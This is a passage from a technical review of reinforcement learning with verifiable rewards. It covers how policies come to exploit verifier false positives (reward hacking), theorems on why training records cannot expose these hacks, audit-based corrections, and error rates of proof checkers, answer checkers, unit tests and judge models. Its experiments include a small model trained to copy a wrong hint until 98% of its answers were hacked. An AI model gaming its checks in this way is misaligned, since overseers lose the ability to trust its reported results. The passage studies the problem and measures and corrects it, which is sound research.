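The simplest example has one prompt with three possible responses, one correct, one falsely accepted and one rejected. The policy gives each response its own adjustable number, and a softmax function turns the three numbers into probabilities. In this case the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows exactly when it exceeds one half. If p_G and p_H are the probabilities of the correct and the falsely accepted response, the correct one changes at the rate

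$$\dot p_G = p_G(1-p)\,\big[\,p_G - p_G^2 - p_H^2 + p(1-p)\,\big]$$

and swapping the two labels gives the rate for the false positive.

| Correct / false positive / rejected | Hacked share | Rate of change, correct | Rate of change, false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 33%, falling | +0.070 | +0.019 |
| 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 83%, rising | +0.003 | +0.096 |
| 0.1 / 0.7 / 0.2 | 87.5%, rising | −0.005 | +0.050 |

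When the correct, false-positive and rejected responses have probabilities of 0.4/0.2/0.4, the false positive becomes more likely, but the correct response gains faster, so the hacked share falls. At 0.1/0.5/0.4, the hacked share rises, but the correct response still becomes slightly more likely because both accepted responses take probability from the rejected one. At 0.1/0.7/0.2, the rejected response has less probability to lose, and the false positive also takes some from the correct response, which is reward hacking.

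This happens because the policy samples the more likely of two accepted responses more often, and so reinforces it more often, even though the verifier scores both the same. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) derives the same formula for any two equally rewarded responses. It contrasts this with the ideal solution to training with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. That solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β sets the size of the penalty, and then rescales. Correct responses and false positives get the same multiplier, so false positives keep the same share of the accepted responses to each prompt. If a policy started with probabilities of 0.1 for the correct response, 0.5 for the false positive and 0.4 for rejected responses, it could at best approach 0.17 for the correct response and 0.83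 for the false positive. The correct response would gain only from the probability that rejected responses lose.

Real policies also share weights across prompts, which can help or hurt. Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right product and one wrong answer to each problem. The share of hacked answers began at about 13%. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training reduced the share to 2.5%, because the verifier rejected each problem's wrong answer on the other 63 problems and the shared weights spread the penalty. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average. That rise was within the variation between runs, but at a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points on average and rose in all ten runs.

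When a verifier wrongly rewards a mistake on some prompts, correctly rejecting the same mistake on others can undo the effect. This is the closest RLVR comes to correcting a false positive on its own.

### Why the training record cannot reveal false positives

Moya and colleagues prove that, without some outside knowledge of what counts as correct, developers cannot be sure of noticing when false positives spread as the reward rises. This holds even if they can see every prompt, sampled response and score, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients.

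Suppose two companies train the same starting model on the list problem with the same tests, none of which contains a negative number. One wants the function to work on any list, while the other will use it only on prices, which are never negative. The program that starts from 0 is a false positive for the first company and a correct answer for the second. If both runs use the same random choices, they sample the same responses, receive the same scores and make the same update at every step.

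The two companies have the same record, so an alarm computed from it must go off for both or for neither. If their random choices differ, the records still have the same probability distribution, so the chance of a correct alarm at the first company equals the chance of a false alarm at the second. Training for longer does not help, because every additional score comes from the same tests.

Knowing that false positives exist does not reveal which responses they are. For any standard of correctness under which the policy writes both right and wrong accepted responses, swapping the labels on all accepted responses gives another standard that also fits the verifier's record and also has false positives. A monitor that reads only this record will classify a given accepted response the same way under both standards, so it must be wrong under one of them. If it guesses at random, its error probabilities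 under the two standards add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

The same swap shows that no adjustment to training based only on the record is guaranteed to make false positives less likely without also making correct responses less likely. An adjustment that succeeds under the original standard makes correct responses less likely under the swapped one. The result applies to common forms of regularisation, which limit how the policy changes without using any information about correctness.

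The penalty for drift offers weaker protection. If training starts at the reference model with acceptance p₀, Moya and colleagues show that the penalty keeps the KL divergence from the reference below (1 − p₀)/β. The probability of a false positive can then change by at most the square root of half that bound. When p₀ is 0.5, guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 requires a β of 25, but with a penalty that strong, the best policy raises acceptance only from 50% to about 51%. With a β of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, the bound on the change is about 16, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1.

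### A demonstration with a language model

Moya and colleagues then tested whether this happens in ordinary training, with sampled responses and finite steps, using the small language model Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave a table for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and the model had to apply it to six digits to produce a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits correct and an error in the first ten, so copying the hint earned full reward.

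The model first learned from examples to solve the task, to copy the hint and to give rejected answers. It was then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 responses per round and no penalty for drift. On test prompts, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share rose from 56% to 98%. All five runs showed the same pattern, as did five more with a different mix of examples.

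The result shows how completely a policy can switch to a false positive within 320 sampled responses. It does not show how often policies find such shortcuts on their own, because the researchers put the shortcut in every prompt and trained the model to use it beforehand. The hacked share started above one half in both sets of runs, and the three-response example predicts growth from any share above one half, but the experiment did not test whether the starting share caused the outcome.

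### Adding information through audits

If the record lacks information about correctness, developers can add some by auditing responses that the verifier accepted to find out whether they are actually correct. Moya and colleagues use these audits to estimate the change to the weights that would most increase false positives. They remove the part of that change that would also alter the acceptance rate, then move the weights in the opposite direction to what remains. To a first approximation, the acceptance rate keeps growing as it would have without the correction, so any probability that the correction takes from false positives goes to correct responses.

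Developers can audit a random sample of accepted responses instead of all of them. If they audit each one with a probability of one in four and count each false positive they find four times, their estimate is right on average but noisier than one from a full audit.

In the language-model experiment, auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%, with false positives at 4.4%, and cut the average number of audits per run from about 293 to 72. A simpler correction that skipped the adjustment for acceptance finished just as high, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with quarter auditing, so the audit labels explain most of the benefit. The simpler correction was slower, however. After five rounds with full auditing, it had reached 65.6% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0% for the full method.

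Their theorem also limits how high the hacked share can go:

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big)$$

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on false positives, and D is the greatest upward pressure the verifier reward puts on the hacked share. For illustration, if D = 1 and λκ = 5, the bound eventually settles at 5%. The guarantee assumes the audits cover every false positive the policy produces throughout training and that every audit label is right. Random audits approximate the first condition because any accepted response might be chosen. A fixed audit set is riskier. In the artificial problem, auditing only a small fixed fraction of responses left the final probability of false positives high.

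### How far the limits apply

The impossibility results are worst-case results, because they require a method to work under every standard of correctness that fits the verifier's scores, including standards nobody holds. In the list problem, one such standard swaps the labels, making the faulty program right and the sound one wrong. The proofs also ignore what the prompts and responses mean. A programmer who reads "largest number in a list" and sees a running maximum that starts at 0 can find the error using only the record and an understanding of the task. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out the alternative standards and remove the obstacle.

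The check that Helff and colleagues built uses one piece of outside knowledge, that a real rule should still work after someone renames the trains. They applied it to finished responses, without access to the model's weights or reasoning. It found more than 80 false positives among the 1,000 answers from GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, at its highest reasoning setting.

The proofs do not apply to monitors with outside knowledge, but these monitors still miss many hacks. Gupta and Joshi report on a language model that looked for reward hacking in the work of coding agents. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of its alarms with the proportion of cases it catches, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts at once. On hacks that depended on the meaning of the task, it scored between 0 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

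The impossibility results still hold without the assumption that there are no false negatives, because allowing them only adds more standards that fit the record. The remedy is affected more, because fewer false positives no longer guarantee more correct responses. Suppose that 30 responses in 100 are correct and accepted, 20 are false positives, and 20 are correct but rejected. If training changes these to 35, 18 and 5, the reward rises from 50 to 53 and false positives decline, but the number of correct responses falls from 50 to 40. Detecting this loss would require auditing some rejected responses as well as accepted ones.

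The proofs apply to any fixed scorer that accepts or rejects responses, including a frozen reward model with a pass mark. They don't show how many false positives a particular scorer has, so they don't show that verifiers are as unreliable as reward models. A verifier with no false positives can train a policy perfectly well, but its training record would look the same as that of a verifier whose accepted answers were often wrong. Developers who want to treat a score as ground truth therefore have to examine the verifier itself and establish what its acceptance of an answer proves.

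## What each kind of verifier establishes about an answer

A verifier can check only what a program or model can evaluate, which may be the designers' goal itself, something close to it, or a rough sign of it. The table lists five common kinds of verifier, starting with the one whose check is closest to the goal.

| Verifier | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The policy won under the coded rules | Whether it would beat other opponents |
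| Proof checker | The formal statement is true | Whether that statement expresses the intended problem |
| Answer checker | The final answer matches the answer key | Whether the reasoning is valid and the key is right |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | What it does on every other input |
| Judge model | A language model found the response acceptable | Whether the response is acceptable |

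The order reflects what a pass means, not how often the verifier errs. An answer checker can reject many right answers and still give reliable passes. Nearly all the published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs that researchers collected and checked. Gupta and Joshi warn that such rates may understate how often a policy in training produces wrong answers that pass, because its outputs keep changing.

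### Games

In chess, a program that recognises checkmate applies the same rule that makes the position a win, so if the designers want a policy that wins, the verifier's reward is the same as the intended reward. The verifier's error rate is zero unless the software has a bug.

A win in a game shows only that the policy beat the opponent it faced. A policy that trains against a weak opponent may learn to set a trap that any good player would see. If the designers have a goal other than winning, such as teaching beginners chess, the result of the game is a proxy for that goal.

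### Formal proofs

A formal proof settles a mathematical theorem much as checkmate settles a chess game. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes its statement. A working kernel rejects a policy's faulty proof, even if the argument is plausible.

However, the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. Most problems are first written in ordinary language, and a person or a language model has to translate them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems and found many translations that changed the problem. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the equality cases. An early Lean version of another problem contained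 assumptions that no object could satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough.

A Lean formula can also look identical to the one in a textbook but mean something different, because Lean's conventions differ. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and its subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is also 0.

Even experts can miss such errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's Aristotle system solved a formal version of Problem 124 from the list of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

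The audit ran automated checks on 13 released versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, a program could prove that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate, because several of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same collection, one problem can trigger several checks, and many findings are only warnings. All 199 findings about axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, came from one collection, ProverBench. If a problem file lists its own claim as an axiom, a solver can cite the claim instead of proving it.

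Faulty statements can raise or lower the number of passes. Researchers corrected 20 problems that were unprovable as originally stated. Two models had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions. When other researchers repaired statements in the ProofNet collection that had been too weak, the tested models passed less often. If such statements were used for training, every response to an unprovable one would score zero, so the policy would learn nothing from it, while a statement that was too weak would reward the policy for an easier proof.

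The software around the kernel can fail as well. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success for a proof the kernel had never properly checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

### Final answers in mathematics

Most training on mathematics uses an answer checker instead of formal proofs. The checker usually converts the final answer to a standard form before comparing it with the key. A pass shows that the two match, but not how the policy reached the answer. On a yes-or-no question, a policy that guesses will pass half the time, whatever argument it writes first.

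Even if the designers care only about the final answer, matching it to an answer key is only as reliable as the key, and some keys are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhu and Kang that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of problems that ask for a database query. The study also found that 16.4% of a set of answers a checker had marked wrong were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

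Researchers usually report a checker's accuracy as precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, and recall, the share of right responses that the checker accepts. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, collected 8,000 responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label each response as right or wrong. Human annotators largely agreed with its labels on a sample of 200. On responses from the strongest model, all three popular checkers had a precision above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on one of the harder datasets. Gupta and Joshi, who cite a later version of the study, give an average recall of 86% to 93% in mathematics and 35% to 58% on general-science questions.

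Cai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran a rule-based checker on 500 responses from an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to problems from MATH-500, a standard test set. The model scores about 52% on this set, so many of its answers must have been wrong. The checker accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones.

The checker mostly errs by rejecting right answers. A right answer can be written in many ways, and the checker accepts only those that its rules can turn into the reference. An angle of 90° can be written as 0.5π, and 3 hours as 180 minutes, but a checker without a rule for each conversion will reject one of the forms. A wrong answer passes only if the rules happen to turn it into the reference, which is unlikely for a specific number or formula.

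These false negatives can make up a large share of all rejections. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. A checker with 86% recall can produce a similar share. If 80 of 100 responses are correct and the checker rejects 14% of those, it rejects about 11 correct responses along with the 20 wrong ones, so about 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower on answers from stronger models. They attribute this to stronger models solving complex problems that weaker models can't, since the answers to those problems are harder to compare. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject a larger share of the policy's correct answers as the policy improves.

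### How much the checker's settings matter

The choice of checker, and even its settings, can matter more than the difficulty of the mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured this without model responses by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false negative. Xin tested four checker configurations, each only on the kinds of rewriting it is claimed to handle.

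The four configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The two lowest figures come from the same library, math-verify, under two settings that disagreed on half of the cases. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures under the default setting and 74.1% under the other. The configuration that accepted 87.3% never rejected a right answer, but it crashed or returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7%, which would probably earn the policy no reward in training.

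These figures do not estimate how many right answers a checker rejects in practice, because policies do not produce the rewritings in the proportions Xin chose. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare formats. Without them, the range narrowed to 57.5–88.3%, and the top two configurations swapped ranks.

Xin also found that the checker configuration that never rejected a right answer accepted some wrong ones. It allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000, presumably to tolerate rounding. It therefore rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Across references of all sizes, it accepted 16% of off-by-one answers.

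False positives can also come from the step that finds the answer in the response. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), math-verify accepted all ten test responses that mentioned the right value in passing but did not state it as the final answer. These count as errors only if the designers require a clearly marked answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct responses in the test. However, it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, while math-verify parsed 90, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test did not include.

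### Unit tests

Passing a test suite shows that a program behaved as expected on the few inputs tested, not on every input users may give it. A test suite's errors tend to be false positives because it accepts any program whose bugs the tests miss, whereas an answer checker usually rejects answers it does not recognise.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was an early measurement of how often tests accept incorrect programs. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that many developers used to compare coding models. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding the tests 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the score allowed. The study also found mistakes in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

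The newer evidence concerns MBPP, another set of short Python problems, which developers also use for training. Each task has about three original tests, and a later project generated about 105 more per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model before any training. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. All of these failures came from about a third of the tasks for which Zhang could measure the rate.

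But a program that fails an extra test is not necessarily wrong. Zhang later trained the model on the original tests and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, expected a different convention, or ran out of time. As Zhang found more of these problems, the estimated share of wrong programs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. If the same proportion held for the programs sampled before training, about 7% of those that passed the original tests were wrong, roughly half of what the raw comparison suggests.

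Adding tests reduces false positives but can introduce false negatives, because each new test may be wrong. The extra tests for MBPP do not replace the original ones. The two sets share no tests on 313 of the 378 tasks, so a program can pass 105 extra tests and fail one of the original three. Later audits helped fix similar gaps in test suites for larger tasks, such as the software repairs in the SWE-bench benchmark.

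### Judge models and rubrics

Developers often use a language model as the judge when no program can compare answers reliably. The model reads the response, usually alongside a reference answer, and accepts or rejects it. It can treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as the same answer without a rule for converting units. This model, which developers call a verifier, is a network fitted to data, like a reward model, and a pass is its prediction that the response is right.

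Judges can recover some of the right answers that rules miss. Huang and colleagues tested several on the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, about a sixth of which were right. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, accepted 51% of those right responses, and 84% of the responses it accepted were right. The best judge, which was trained for this purpose, accepted 86% of the right responses, and 90% of the responses it accepted were right.

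Judges' error rates vary widely. On the same 500 MATH-500 responses where the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, Cai and colleagues report that a language-model judge accepted 168 wrong ones and rejected 81 right ones. Gupta and Joshi describe this as 33.6% false positives, but that figure is a share of all the responses, not of the wrong ones. If about 240 responses were wrong, as the policy's 52% accuracy suggests, the judge accepted around 70% of them. The judge was wrong on 249 of the 500 responses, so it was about as accurate as a coin toss. In one case, it gave full marks to a response that miscopied the problem and then repeatedly printed empty answer boxes.

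Other judges do much better. Cai and colleagues used TinyV, a small model built to check mathematical answers, to recheck responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. It accepted 93% of the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones. Judges can also err towards rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge, working without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the review, nine leading models provide about as much information as two independent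 judges. Researchers have also found short phrases and symbols that lead many judges to accept a response regardless of its content.

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where there may be no single reference answer, developers often write a rubric, which lists criteria that a good response should meet. The judge decides whether the response meets each one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. In medicine, the judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8%. In science, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. In another study, 18 judges were between 56% and 85% accurate on criteria that were hard to decide, where guessing scores 50%. These figures measure agreement about whether a response meets the criteria, not whether the criteria describe a good response.

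### Estimation error and specification error

A reward model and a rule-based verifier go wrong for different reasons. A reward model generalises from a finite set of judgments, so its mistakes are estimation errors, and fresh labels can reduce many of them. A rule-based verifier applies fixed rules, so if it accepts a bad response, the rules omit or misstate something the designers want. More training data can't fix this specification error because the verifier doesn't learn from data.

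Ray tested verifiers on tool calls, which are structured requests in which a model names a piece of software and supplies its inputs. A verifier that checked only whether the required fields were present accepted 437 of 500 wrong requests. Ray then added checks one at a time. Checking the tool's name lowered the number to 374, checking the values in the fields to 187, rejecting extra fields to 124, and rejecting duplicate fields to 62. Requiring the response to contain nothing but the request lowered it to zero. Ray designed both the flawed verifier and the requests, so the numbers do not show how often such gaps occur in practice.

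A verifier accepts too much if its specification leaves out a requirement and rejects too much if the specification adds one the designers never intended, so the direction of its errors shows which mistake the specification contains. Answer checkers in effect add a requirement about notation. The verifier for the train puzzles that Helff and colleagues studied left out the requirement that the response state a rule. A Lean translation can contain either mistake. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model.

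A test suite and a reward model's training set are both finite samples, but their gaps cause different errors. A reward model predicts a score for every response, including kinds it has never seen, and the prediction can be too high or too low. A test suite checks only the inputs it includes, so in effect a program that passes is treated as correct on all the others. If every test is right, an incomplete suite can never reject a correct program, so its gaps produce only false positives.

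Specification errors are often easier to locate than a reward model's errors, because people can read the rules. Xin could trace the off-by-one error to a single tolerance in the code and predict exactly where it would appear. Nobody can read a reward model's weights this way, so developers have to look for its errors by testing it on samples. Reading the rules does not catch every error, as the Erdős problem showed. Specification errors are also repeatable, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. This repeatability affects whether training can exploit them.

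A judge with a rubric can make both kinds of error. Suppose a medical rubric gives credit for the right drug and dose but omits allergies. A poor judge might misread the dose, which better training could correct. But even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would accept an answer that recommends the drug to a patient who has just reported an allergy to it, until someone added the missing criterion.

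## Which verifier errors training averages out and which it learns to exploit

A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, if the grading software crashes on one response in ten regardless of content and records each crash as a fail, the resulting false negatives are random. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on another feature of the response, such as its format, its length or a particular word. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" makes systematic errors, as does a test suite that never tries a negative number. A policy can learn to produce or avoid the features that make systematic errors more likely, but it cannot learn to cause random crashes.

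### How random errors leave the ranking intact

Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones, both at random. A correct response then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. If the policy answers correctly with probability c, its expected reward is

$$0.9\,c + 0.2\,(1-c) = 0.2 + 0.7\,c$$

In general, the expected reward is FPR + J·c, where c is the probability of a correct response, FPR is the false-positive rate, and J is the true-positive rate (the share of correct responses the verifier accepts) minus FPR. Here J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Raising the expected reward still means raising c, but the signal is only 0.7 times as strong as with a perfect verifier.

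This relaxes one of the conditions for self-correction, because the average reward only has to increase with the intended value, not equal it. In the earlier example, options A and B were worth 0.5 and 0.6. This verifier gives them average rewards of 0.55 and 0.62, so a learner that keeps trying both will overestimate both but still prefer B.

But the error rate must be the same for both options. When the tests accepted four out of five of A's wrong programs, A's average reward was 0.9, higher than B's. If the tests had also accepted four out of five of B's wrong programs, B's average reward would have been 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92, still higher than A's.

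### What random errors cost

GRPO divides each score by the group's standard deviation, so J alone does not set the strength of the signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. They then derive how fast the probability of a correct response changes:

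$$\dot c = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}, \qquad a = \text{FPR} + J c$$

Here η is the learning rate and a is the acceptance rate. When the policy solves a problem half the time, the gap is 1.41 with the example verifier and 2 with a perfect one, a ratio of about 0.7, in line with J. When the policy solves it 5% of the time, the gap is 1.65 instead of 4.59, or 36% of the perfect verifier's gap. Random false positives therefore do the most damage on hard problems, where they outnumber real successes.

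If J is above 0, the policy improves until it is always right. If J is 0, it does not learn, and if J is below 0, it gets worse until it is always wrong. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, and that a J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps. If training penalizes drift from a reference model, the policy in all three cases settles somewhere between that model and the extreme.

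To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, it solved an average of 20.8% across five runs with a perfect verifier, and 18.6% with the example's 20% false positive rate and 10% false negative rate. With J at 0 it reached 13.4%, and with J at −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

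The boundary at 0 is clear, but the claim about where training ends up is an extrapolation, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. The software may also have contributed to the collapse at −0.1, because it gave a reward of zero to responses over the length limit and so added false negatives.

Of two runs with a J of 0.3, the one whose verifier rejected 70% of correct programs reached 16.0% accuracy, and the one whose verifier accepted 70% of wrong programs reached 14.6%. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite order, because in it false negatives slow the final approach to perfect accuracy. The formula for the gap explains the result better, since at the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

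If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the scaling. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 turns a pass into 1.14 and a fail into −0.29, so the average reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this adjustment. Without normalisation, it acts like a higher learning rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe Cai and colleagues' correction this way in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. That correction recovered the accuracy Cai and colleagues had lost to random errors.

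### How much flipping a policy tolerates

If a verifier flips its verdicts at random with probability f, then J is 1 − 2f, so learning should survive any rate below 50%. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They used GRPO with groups of eight responses and sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group. Late in training, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the clean baseline of 0.890 at flip rates up to 20%, about 2 points below the baseline at 30%, and sharply lower at 40%.

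Other researchers have cited this work for a tolerance of up to 15%, but Plesner and colleagues claim no general threshold. Their validation set has only 90 problems, and at a flip rate of 20% the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Responses without a code block always received a penalty of −0.25, which the flips did not affect, so training could still teach the policy to produce code blocks at a flip rate of 50%.

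Inverting a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a 10% rate the policy gets nine correct comparisons for each exactly reversed one. Flipping single responses scrambles the comparison within a group. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.891 for whole-group flips, 0.864 for flipped responses and 0.854 for flipped tests, although the last two figures come from only two runs each.

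In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards at random, which leaves a J of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 67 points, ending about 3 points below training with clean rewards. Zhu and Kang (2026) object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this kind of noise is unrealistic, because most verifiers apply fixed rules and make the same error on the same response every time. The benchmark is also a problem, because scores on MATH-500 can rise even when the reward carries no information.

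### Score gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the theory predicts no improvement. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a newer test, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

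One explanation is that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found the same split, with clear gains for the Qwen base model and little or no benefit for Llama. Random rewards supply no answers, so the training must somehow make the model more likely to use what it has stored. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that such training switches the model from general reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

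Shao and colleagues instead blame clipping, the limit on how far one update can change a probability. A coin-toss reward pushes each response's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel, but clipping can upset the balance. GRPO usually applies the limits to each token. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times that value. Repeated steps on one batch can lower the probability to 0.72, where clipping stops the downward push but not the upward one. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the upward push. This favours tokens the model already prefers, and Shao and colleagues argue that it strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of code.

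Gupta and Joshi also describe work that finds this bias too small to carry a signal. That work reports gains outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. It also disputes that contamination explains its results, since none of its training datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

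A newer experiment supports the idea that random rewards bring out abilities the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Some prompts also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results with and without this instruction differed sharply, although neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any mathematics.

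Under all these explanations, a gain on an old benchmark does not show that the policy learned from a noisy verifier's verdicts. Showing that requires a control run with uninformative rewards, which Rad and colleagues included. Their control, with J at 0, gained only 0.6 points, so most of the 5.8 points gained with the example verifier must have come from its signal. The result from Lv and colleagues is harder to interpret because they measured it on the benchmark where random rewards worked so well.

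### Wrong answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes

Shao and colleagues also trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and accuracy on MATH-500 still came within 5% of training on correct keys. The keys were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself given and the original checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 models and manual sampling, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems.

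The same model scored lower after training on the cleaned set of wrong keys than after training on correct keys, by 9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on AIME and 8.5% on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Compared with the untrained model, it was more accurate on the first attempt but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when given several attempts. Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to a feedback loop in which the key rewards a mistake the model already tends to make, and each reward makes that mistake more likely.

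These false positives are systematic, and the policy can produce them from the start. On a problem with a wrong answer key, every right answer fails and a familiar wrong answer passes, so J is negative for that problem no matter how good the verifier is on others. The damage grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five improved algorithms, and none did noticeably better than plain GRPO. One was a correction from Cai and colleagues, which assumes that errors occur independently at known rates.

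Unreachable errors also did harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model, probably because almost every response fails and GRPO gives a very large advantage to the rare one that passes by luck. Training on such a key can lead the policy to guess even if it cannot predict the number.

Human annotation errors in existing data did similar harm. Zhu and Kang also corrected the sample of database-query problems in which they had found many such errors. Five models trained on the original sample scored 5–12% lower than the same models trained on the corrected one.

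### Systematic errors on an arithmetic task

Real datasets contain many kinds of error, so it is hard to tell which ones harm training. Egashira and colleagues used a task simple enough for them to control the errors, sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer exactly and generate new questions without limit, so memorised answers can't inflate the scores. The researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two models that had not been instruction-tuned, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four responses per question.

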